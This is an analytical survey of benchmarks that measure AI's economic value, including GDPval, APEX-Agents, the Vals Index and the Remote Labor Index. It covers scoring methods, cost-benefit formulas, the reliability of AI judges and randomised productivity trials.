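Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score at 1600 and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866. The 266-point gap means judges should prefer Claude's work over DeepSeek's about 82 per cent of the time. The next two models score 1857 and 1856, so the differences among the top three are within the margin of error of about 26 points either way.

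The ratings don't show how often Claude would beat a professional, and they wouldn't change if every model improved by the same amount. As Zhu notes, the scale also has no fixed maximum, so Claude's 1866 is not a percentage of a top score. Some researchers nevertheless convert the rating to a percentage so that they can average it with other scores. *WorkGenesis* (2026) gives the formula as (Elo − 500) / 2000, which makes Claude's rating 68.3 per cent, but this is not the share of tasks Claude passed.

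### GDPval's calculation of time and cost

When GDPval appeared, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated its finding that leading models could complete the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. That figure compares only the time the AI takes to produce something with the time a person takes to do the job. An appendix to the GDPval paper adds the time to check the AI's work and, if it isn't good enough, to do the job by hand:

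expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − *w*) × human time

Here *w* is the AI's win rate, so 1 − *w* is the share of its work that the reviewer rejects. The cost formula is the same with dollars in place of minutes. On average, the human took 404 minutes, worth $361, and a review took 109 minutes, worth $86.

GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person, so it took about 4.5 minutes per task, and its win rate was 39 per cent.

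- Time: 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than the human alone.
- Cost: $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper.

A raw 90-fold speed-up shrinks to 12 per cent. The researchers also consider a worker who keeps asking the AI for a new version until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Raw speed-up | One try, then redo by hand | Keep trying |
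|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The model with the largest raw speed-up made people slower, because they spent 109 minutes reviewing work they usually threw away. With these numbers, AI saves time only if its win rate is above about 28 per cent. The AI's own speed barely matters, since an instant answer from GPT-5 would have raised the gain only from 1.12 to 1.14.

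The win rate matters much more. If we put GPT-5.5's 84.9 per cent into the formula and leave the times unchanged, a task takes 174 minutes and the worker is 2.3 times faster. A model whose work never needed redoing would make the worker 3.6 times faster, and any further gain would require faster or less review. Better models have therefore raised the potential speed gain on these tasks from 12 per cent to more than 100 per cent in under a year, but workers who check the output cannot reach the hundredfold figure.

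These results depend on several assumptions, and changing them can move the answer in either direction:

- *What counts as a rejection.* The formula has the worker redo everything that loses to the human version, though much of it was acceptable. If the worker redid only the bad and catastrophic work, GPT-5's rejection rate would fall from 61 to about 18 per cent, and the speed-up would be 2.2.
- *How long the human takes.* The experts estimated their own times, and other reviewers checked the estimates. In APEX-Agents, a similar test described below, experts estimated 1.70 hours for a sample of tasks that took 1.37 hours when other experts did them. If GDPval's times are too long by the same proportion, GPT-5's speed-up drops to 1.04.
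- *Mistakes that get through.* The formula assumes that reviewers catch every bad product and leaves out the cost of disasters. About 1.8 per cent of GPT-5's products were catastrophic. Suppose reviewers miss one in five of those. Then an average loss of about $15,000 per missed mistake would cancel the whole $54 saving per task.
- *Review of human work.* A supervisor would often check a professional's work too, and the calculation leaves that time out, which makes AI look worse than it should.

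*Joules-to-GDP* applies a stricter version of the same accounting. It credits a win or a tie with the task's full dollar value and a loss with nothing, and it counts the cost of every attempt.

### APEX-Agents and all-or-nothing grading

APEX-Agents, from Mercor, has 480 tasks, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To build it, teams of professionals acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days each, taking the roles of partner, associate and customer (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). The emails, spreadsheets and reports they produced became the AI's workspaces, which hold 166 files on average. The AI gets a task such as working out a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in one file and the earnings in another.

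An AI judge marks each answer against a rubric with about four requirements, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. The judge matched human markers on 98.5 per cent of 747 individual marks, far higher than the agreement rate on GDPval. Markers agree more easily on whether a number is correct than on which of two reports is better.

In the first results, from January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 24.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30 per cent in February, and the Agent Team version of Apodex 1.1 has since reached 38.5 per cent. Artificial Analysis leaves out 28 banking tasks that depend on live data and runs the other 452, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with Mercor's.

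Vidgen and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0 per cent of the time on a single attempt. It passed at least once on 40.0 per cent of tasks, and all eight times on 11.0 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is the useful one for someone who can recognise a right answer quickly, because they can run the model again. If checking an answer means redoing the whole analysis, even the 23 per cent may be of little use.

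All-or-nothing grading also gives low scores to mostly good work. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) sets 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with the full spreadsheet it refers to, and grades the responses against 791 requirements, about 11 per task. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3 per cent of attempts, the highest of 20 model configurations, and the median was 19.3 per cent. An AI that met each requirement 92 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 39 per cent of attempts (0.92^11.3). Real errors tend to occur together, so Argon's true rate per requirement is probably lower than 92 per cent, but it is well above 38 per cent.

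Whether that is good enough to be useful depends on how much work it takes to find the one wrong cell. The researchers work for Surge AI, a training-data company that benefits from showing that models still have plenty to learn.

### The Vals Index

The Vals Index combines eight tests into one number that is supposed to represent AI's potential economic impact. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) averages the tests within four fields and then weights each field by its share of US GDP:

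(8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × legal + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3

On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 70.06 per cent and Gemini 4 Neon third with 69.23, but that order depends on the weights used to calculate the scores.

| | Finance | Coding | Legal | Tax | Vals Index | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 70.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 72.6 | 72.5 | 38.0 | 54.9 | 69.2 | 59.5 |

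Finance and coding carry 89 per cent of the weight in the total score, so a model can do badly at legal and tax work and still rank first. A law firm should therefore use the legal score rather than the total.

The index doesn't measure a share of GDP, though its weights may give that impression. The four sectors make up 15.3 per cent of the economy, and the tests cover only some of the work in each. Finance has a weight of 8.0 because that is the size of the whole finance and insurance sector, including bank branches and claims offices, but the two finance tests cover an analyst's work, such as building financial models in Excel. Vals AI itself calls the weighting a "vast oversimplification".

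The index is more useful for comparing costs, which most leaderboards omit. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $17.94 per test and took about 44 minutes, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored five points lower and cost $3.18. Both cost much more than GPT-5's 76 cents per GDPval task, though the tasks differ, and much less than an $86 review.

### Did coding, science, law and finance rise together?

Scores have improved in all four fields, but nobody can give a single figure for each field's gain since 2025, because the tests change. Vals AI removed its case-law test in May 2026 and a widely used coding test, SWE-Bench Verified, in August because models' scores were too close to the top. In September it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to OpenAI's tables, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 per cent on the old version and 37.3 per cent on the new one, so a chart that joined the two would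 show a fall in ability that did not happen. The index's own chart of scores over time begins in July 2026.

The fairest comparison is therefore between successive models from one company on the same test. The coding, finance and law scores in the table come from Vals AI and are for GPT-6 Astra (September) and GPT-6.2 Astra (in the November ranking). The science scores are OpenAI's own and are for GPT-5.6 Sol (July) and GPT-6 Astra.

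| Field | Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 difficult command-line jobs | 59.6% | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| Finance | EMB | Build complex financial models in Excel | 72.7% | 76.0% | 3.3 |
| Law | Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Produce long pieces of legal work | 7.1% | 16.3% | 9.2 |
| Science | GeneBench Pro | Analyse genetic and biological data | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 |

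Law gained the most points but started very low, and no model in Vals AI's detailed table passes more than 27.1 per cent of that test. This is partly because the marking is strict. In Artificial Analysis' version of the same benchmark, a document that meets every requirement but contains one material fabrication gets no credit.

The pattern is less regular for other companies and periods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November, scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5, from September, on the finance test (77.4 against 75.8 per cent) but lower on law (5.0 against 9.2 per cent), and both scored 65.2 on coding. On APEX-Agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5, also from 2025, in consulting (22.7 against 12.3 per cent) and law (18.9 against 15.3 per cent), while both scored 27.3 per cent in banking.

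The gains are larger over several months. In science, OpenAI's July table lists GPT-5.5, from April, at 12 per cent on GeneBench Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.7 per cent. Its September table lists the same GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3 per cent, so differences of three or four points between tables may come from how the company ran the test. OpenAI's tables also leave out competitors on several tests, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* pointed out.

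The evidence therefore suggests that scores have generally risen across the four fields, with large differences in pace and level.

### What Epoch AI concluded in February 2026

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. They argue that scores approaching 100 per cent on these tests would change how people do their jobs without replacing the jobs.

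Their main reason is that all three tests are one-shot. The AI gets a single prompt, works alone and hands in a result. In an office, people ask the client what they want, show drafts and revise them. GDPval also supplies only the files that matter to the task. APEX-Agents includes irrelevant and half-finished files but still states exactly what the answer should contain. None of the tests involves a company's wider policies or strategy.

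So Brand and Burnham expect AI to change professional work much as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the result. That would still be valuable, and they expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness. The predicted shift towards checking also fits GDPval's cost formula, in which review becomes the largest cost once the AI seldom fails.

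The best evidence for their concern about clear instructions is an experiment in which Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42 per cent of their length by removing details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The effect may be smaller for today's models, which are much better than GPT-5.

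Test designers have responded to this criticism. *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the agent a brief request and a large workspace, and requires it to meet the whole rubric. The paper notes that GDPval's own graders rated 89 per cent of its public tasks as well specified. Such clear specification is good practice in an exam but unusual in a job.

### Other reasons a score can be too high or too low

AI can find some of the answers online. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the AI is allowed to search the internet. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 per cent of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write after looking up what happened. APEX-Agents avoids this problem by switching off web search, but its tasks and answers are public, so a developer could train a model on them,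 deliberately or by accident.

Old questions can inflate scores even when a model doesn't search for the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on the new version, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The scores may have fallen only because the new flaws are harder, but Astra still beat the older model. Private tests, such as six of the eight in the Vals Index, reduce the risk that models have seen the questions, but outsiders can't inspect them.

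A weak harness instead understates what models can do. Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents has this problem because its harness gives models 79 tools to manage, many of which merely wrap ordinary programming tools that the models already know. In GDPval, telling GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by five points, and letting it reason for longer raised its score by up to 6.1 points. The most extreme recent case comes from outside professional work. Buntz reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar games in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

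Scores also come out too low when designers choose tasks because models fail them. The experts who wrote APEX-Agents could run GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on a draft task and then make it harder. This keeps the test useful for longer, but the tasks no longer represent a normal week's work, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much they differ from it. Testing drafts on these models may even have affected the ranking. All three scored about 18 per cent, and the two models that beat them, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, weren't available to the experts. This is consistent with a bias against the first three, although GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5 and might have scored higher anyway.

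Because there are errors in both directions, it helps to compare more than one test of the same occupation, and the results often disagree. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge and compares its results with GDPval's. In law, the best models won at least half of GDPval's comparisons, but fifteen models averaged only 42.2 per cent on ORQA. For nurse practitioners' work, the GDPval win rate was below 25 per cent, but the ORQA score was 82.8. ORQA's legal questions require the AI to identify the exact provision that applies, while GDPval rewards a good long document, so a model that writes a persuasive memo but cites the wrong rule could do well on GDPval and badly on ORQA.

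The agreement is better across occupations but still loose. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated a separate test for each occupation, and the rank correlation between its scores and GDPval's averaged 0.67. That is high enough to guess which occupations AI handles well, but too low for a firm to decide from one score whether to hand a particular job to AI.

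## Checking how much paid work the tests leave out

Professionals wrote the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents for those tests. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already finished, most of them for paying clients, so it is a more direct test of whether AI can do paid work. AI does far worse on it. In July 2026, the best automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, was 15.8 per cent.

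### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, and bought samples of their past work for $41 on average. They discarded more than half as incomplete or unsuitable.

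Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished product. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring, with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut. In another, the client supplies only a recorded voiceover and wants a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company.

The projects cost $143,991 in total and $633 on average, but half cost $200 or less. The most expensive cost $22,500, about 16 per cent of the total. Freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5.

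Three people compare each product made by AI with the freelancer's, and the AI's passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first, but found that a design could meet every requirement and still look amateurish. Judges took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval's experts. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because nearly every AI product failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3 per cent of the work would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers' checks are better evidence. They re-examined every product that passed, and two researchers regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the judges had wrongly failed.

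| Published | AI | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, give Fable 5's pass rate as 16.1 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers had evaluated the rest. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The later figure of 15.8 per cent matches 38 passes out of 240.

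Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no margin of error, but a simple calculation for 38 passes in 240 projects gives a range of about 11 to 20 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are only five projects apart, which could be chance, but Fable 5's lead over both probably isn't. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

In the 2025 results, AI did best at sound effects, logos, written reports, interactive charts and separating vocals from music. Judges found poor quality in 46 per cent of its products, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The 2026 models make better-looking work, but Fable 5's ring had crudely rounded prongs, and no client would have accepted it as finished.

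### Better models or a better setup

Brand and Burnham suspected that the original setup understated what models could do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI had already improved it by the time they tested Claude Opus 4.5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the further changes made for the latest results, from July.

| | First results, 2025 | July 2026 |
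|---|---|---|
| Harness | Scale AI's own, the OpenHands harness, or a finished product such as Manus | Claude Code or Codex CLI, plus a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed | More than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work |
| Time per project | One hour in Scale AI's harness | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
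| Review before delivery | At most an instruction to check the work | A separate critic agent |

AI agents tend to overrate their own work, so a critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves the result or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful but gives no figure for its effect.

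The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent therefore combines better models with a better setup. The July announcement includes no run of the same model in both setups, which would show how much each contributed. But Opus 4.5 scored only 3.8 per cent after the first improvements to the setup, so more time and software did not bring a large gain by themselves. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with a critic, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects. It had three times the budget, but mainly because it costs more per word, so most of that gain probably came from the model.

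The rise from 4.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 is harder to explain, because the model, the harness and the budget all changed, and the critic was new.

Forecasters need to know how much each change helped, because developers can keep improving models but can raise the time limit from one hour to 24 only once. The odds of success, meaning passes per failure, rose about 7.3-fold in the nine months to July. If they rose as much again in the next nine, the automation rate would be 58 per cent in April 2027. If half of the proportional gain came from the setup and did not recur, the rate would be 34 per cent. Both figures rest on two data points, so neither is a serious prediction, but the gap between them shows how much the forecast depends on the missing experiment.

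### Longer projects are not harder for AI

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on time horizons. Researchers record how long each task takes a person, fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time, and find the task length at which the model succeeds, say, half the time. If that length doubles every few months, they can extend the trend to estimate when AI will handle tasks that take a person a day or a month.

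The time-horizon method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects take humans longer. If a model passes about 16 per cent of projects of every length, its success rate never reaches 50 per cent, so there is no time horizon to calculate. The Center for AI Safety explains this pattern with examples: current AI can't transcribe music or test a game by playing it, which can be quick work for a professional, but it finishes some digital art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

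A forecast of when AI will manage a 29-hour task is therefore not a forecast of when it will manage the average project in this index. Length alone also doesn't make a project safe from automation. A firm deciding what to give AI should consider the type of work before the hours it takes.

Other tests do show success falling with length. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, describes OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The best setting tested, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of them, and performance dropped sharply on longer tasks. Most of the tasks are chains of steps across office programs, so a longer task gives the AI more chances to lose track of something. In the Remote Labor Index, longer projects may simply be a different kind of work.

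Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, because that also depends on their ability. They counted the steps in a task instead and found that agents' success in software engineering fell sharply as the steps increased. Time horizons, which rely on human time, may therefore work well within one field, such as coding, but poorly across several.

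The flat line is also not very precise. Dividing Fable 5's 38 successes into five groups by project length would leave about eight in each, so a moderate slope could easily go unnoticed. Freelancers estimated their own hours, and 16 per cent of the projects have no recorded time.

### An automated judge passed too much

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both products in the right programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set the AI judge's pass mark using four earlier systems, which human judges had given a combined automation rate of 3.3 per cent. They then used the AI judge to assess two newer models.

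| | Human judges | AI judge | Wrong passes by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 projects (6.3%) | 43 projects (17.9%) | At least 28 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 projects (8.3%) | 45 projects (18.8%) | At least 25 of 45 |

The AI judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the automation rates it gave the newest two were two to three times too high. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The brief asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and made an attractive picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the model is crude, and AI agents still operate that kind of software badly.

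AI judges are therefore reasonable for comparing models, which is how Artificial Analysis uses them in GDPval-AA, but they are not reliable for estimating how much work AI can do. Newer models produce more convincing failures, so a pass mark that was right for last year's models can be wrong for this year's. To save money, researchers could have the AI judge rank all the models and pay people to grade a sample of each new generation's work, which would show how far the pass mark had drifted.

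The same problem affects a company that uses one AI to check another's work. If the company had relied on this judge, a client would have rejected more than half of the products it accepted.

### Does it pay to try AI first?

GDPval's cost formula also works for a client who has AI attempt a project and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough, if the automation rate replaces the win rate. Suppose the freelancer charges $600, roughly the average in the index, the AI uses its whole budget, and review is free.

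- With Opus 4.8, the client pays $50 + 0.917 × $600 = $600, exactly what the freelancer alone would have cost.
- With Fable 5, the client pays $150 + 0.842 × $600 = $655, which is $55 more than the freelancer.

Fable 5, the better model, loses money here because its automation rate is about twice that of Opus 4.8 but its budget is three times as large. Attempts break even when the automation rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the freelancer's price, which is 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 25 per cent for Fable 5. If the client had relied on the AI judge's rate of 18.8 per cent for Opus 4.8, they would have expected to save more than $60 per attempt.

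These assumptions are too simple, and relaxing them changes the answer.

Budgets are caps, so the average attempt can cost much less. In the 2025 runs, the cap was $30 but the average attempt cost $2.34. The Center for AI Safety set the July caps high enough that not too many projects would reach them. The average attempt therefore cost less than $150, but the announcement doesn't give the average. Fable 5 breaks even at $95 per attempt, so if its average was $75, it saved the client $20 per attempt before the cost of review.

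The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, which would cost about $9 at the hourly rate GDPval uses for reviewers. But they could compare the AI's work with the freelancer's finished product, which a client wouldn't have. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer as AI's mistakes become less obvious. At GDPval's cost of $86 per review, Fable 5 could save money only if the attempt itself cost less than $9.

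*AI tends to succeed on cheaper projects.* Manus completed 2.5 per cent of the projects but earned $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the total value. That is about $290 per success, less than half the average project price. Every other AI in the first results also earned less per success than the average price. The July announcement gives no dollar figures, but if Fable 5's successes were worth $300 each, an attempt would save $47 on average. The client would lose money if the AI and the review cost more than that.

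Most importantly, a client can choose which projects to send. Suppose that 28 of Fable 5's 38 successes came from 80 projects of a suitable kind, such as audio editing and data charts, and the other 10 came from the remaining 160 projects. The acceptance rate would be 35 per cent for the suitable projects and about 6 per cent for the rest.

| Fable 5 on a $600 project | AI cost | Review | Acceptance rate | Expected cost |
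|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every project | $150 | $0 | 15.8% | $655 |
| Every project, half the budget | $75 | $9 | 15.8% | $589 |
| Suitable projects only | $150 | $9 | 35% | $549 |
| Suitable projects only, half the budget | $75 | $9 | 35% | $474 |

In the last row, the client saves 21 per cent on each suitable project, but only a third of the 240 projects are suitable, so the overall saving is 7 per cent. The split between suitable and unsuitable projects is invented. A client who didn't know which kinds of work AI does well would also have to pay for some failed attempts to find out.

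Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls when each is done by the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI. It leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on review, as if the client knew in advance which attempts would succeed. On the assumptions above, with every attempt costing $150, Fable 5's autoflation would be about 12 per cent, but a client who tried Fable 5 on every project would pay 9 per cent more. Autoflation is therefore best read as an upper limit on current savings.

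### Paid work outside the Remote Labor Index

Upwork sorts its work into 64 categories, and the index covers 23. Mazeika and colleagues left out team projects, open-ended contracts, work that needs conversation with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out most legal work, for privacy reasons. They acknowledge that an AI could score 100 per cent on the index and still do worse than people on the work it doesn't cover.

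Some of the omissions lower AI's score. The researchers excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and copywriting and business writing are missing too. They also note that software makes up a larger share of the jobs on Upwork than a count of categories suggests. AI's success rate across everything clients buy there could therefore be higher than 15.8 per cent. The index is a good record of progress on multimedia, design and similar projects, but it doesn't estimate the share of remote work that AI can do.

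Clark asks what will happen to online employment when the automation rate reaches 80 per cent. People will find new tasks, but Clark expects AI to learn economically useful work faster than people can find work in which they still have an advantage. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn people's new jobs too, unlike a calculator, which replaced people who did sums but couldn't do their next jobs. This is plausible for an AI that could do all that work, but an 80 per cent rate on the present index would leave client relationships and teamwork untested. Demand for freelance services is already shifting as clients adopt AI, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*.

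### Which occupations and wages the tests cover

Wang and colleagues studied the same gap across the whole American labour market. They sampled about 10,000 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks and had an AI model match each sampled task to occupations and skills in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work. They then compared the results with official figures on employment and pay. Human reviewers agreed with about 90 per cent of the matches they checked.

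The benchmark tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6 per cent of American employment. They barely covered several other occupational groups in which people work mostly on computers.

| Occupational group | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
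| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Management is the most important gap for the economic claim because the work is mostly digital and accounts for a large share of total pay. It is also hard to test, since a manager's goals are often vague and the results of a decision may take months to appear. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers choose fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. Developers have the same reasons to choose those fields for training, so management may be missing from the training data as well as from the tests.

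The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of skills. Many of the examples involve getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that these two skills account for 3.1 and 2.4 per cent of employment, respectively, after weighting each skill by its importance in each job. Nearly every job involves dealing with other people, such as persuading a client, training a colleague or keeping a customer's trust for years, but the benchmarks include almost none of this work.

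Physical work is missing for a different reason. Wang and colleagues added two benchmarks for it, but robot tests mostly cover basic movements such as grasping and pushing, or simple instructions such as picking up rubbish. Scores on the tests discussed so far therefore don't show whether AI can do the hands-on work of nurses, electricians or cooks.

The study counts the test examples in each field and doesn't measure how well AI does in that field, so AI could still be useful where there are few tests. Every industry uses software, so better coding agents may also help in fields that have no benchmark of their own. The study includes only nine projects from the Remote Labor Index and leaves out APEX-Agents and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, so coverage of law is probably better now than the 0.3 per cent it reports. GDPval, the broadest of the 43 benchmarks, has tasks in just under half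 of the occupational groups.

A firm can make a rough version of this check with its own payroll. Suppose an architecture practice pays $1 million a year in wages. It spends 30 per cent of that on drawings, 3D models and renderings, the kind of work the Remote Labor Index covers, and the rest on site visits, client meetings, permits and management. If AI could do 15.8 per cent of the drawing, modelling and rendering work to a professional standard, it would replace about $47,000 of work, or 4.7 per cent of the payroll, before the cost of the AI and of checking its work. This estimate counts only work that AI completes alone, not any help it gives the architects with the rest.

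## Reading trials of people working with AI

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index measure what AI produces alone, but most people who use AI at work share the job with it. To find out whether AI helps them, researchers run randomised trials. They choose at random which people may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results with those of a control group that works without it. Random selection should make the groups alike apart from the AI, so a difference too large to be luck is probably its effect.

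A trial also counts the time people spend explaining the task, waiting for an answer, reading it and correcting it, which a benchmark leaves out. GDPval's cost formula used an average review time, whereas a trial measures how long people actually take. A trial can therefore show a loss where a benchmark suggests a gain.

### What to check in a trial

The first studies of generative AI at work, from 2023 and 2024, reported large gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists the main studies. Professionals finished writing tasks much faster with AI, and the less skilled gained most. Customer-support staff became 14 to 15 per cent more productive on average, and novices 34 per cent, though that study followed a company's gradual rollout and wasn't strictly a randomised trial. AI helped management consultants on some tasks and harmed their work on others.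 Programmers finished a set exercise 56 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. These tools all completed text or held a conversation, and none were AI agents.

Who took part in a trial affects how well its result applies elsewhere. Inexperienced workers gained most in customer support, and *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports the same pattern in the Copilot trial. A firm with mostly senior staff should expect less than the average gain.

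The model used in a trial matters too, because trials take so long to run and publish that the model may be old by the time the results appear. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial whose newest model came out in 2024. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted in May that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

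Researchers may also have picked tasks that suit AI. In the Copilot trial, programmers had to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that this task is unlike most programming work and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training.

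The last check is what the researchers measured. Time is a common choice, and it is easy to confuse a percentage of time with a percentage of speed. If AI cuts the time for a task by a share *s*, output per hour rises by

1 / (1 − *s*) − 1

so a 20 per cent cut in time means 25 per cent more output per hour, and a 50 per cent cut doubles it. Time is also misleading if the work gets worse, so the better trials have experts grade the results without knowing who used AI.

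Counts of output are riskier measures, since developers can write longer code or split one change into several without achieving more. People's own impressions are weaker still. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of studies of coding assistants, found that results were more often positive when they came from developers' impressions than from objective measures or statistical tests. It also found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five.

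### Do better models make people faster?

Most trials test one or two models, so they can't show whether people gain more as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested thirteen. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant used either one of the models, in a chat window, or no AI. They did tasks from their own profession, which took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for a grade of at least 2 and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

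Merali found that each additional year of model progress was associated with an 8 per cent cut in the time a task took, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. The cut was 10.7 per cent on analysis and writing tasks. On tasks that needed other tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the cut was 4.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant. AI also raised total pay by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed other tools.

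The weaker result with tools probably reflects the chat interface more than the abilities of current AI. The models in the experiment could exchange only text, so participants had to operate the spreadsheet themselves. An agent can open the file and build the chart, and Merali warns that the experiment's design may understate what agents can do.

The 8 per cent figure mixes two comparisons, one between newer and older models and one between people using AI and people working without it. Merali dated each model by the number of months between ChatGPT's release and the model's own, and entered the people without AI as month zero. If every model saved people 15 per cent of their time, however old it was, the people at month zero would still be the slowest, and a line drawn through all the results would slope downwards as if the models were improving.

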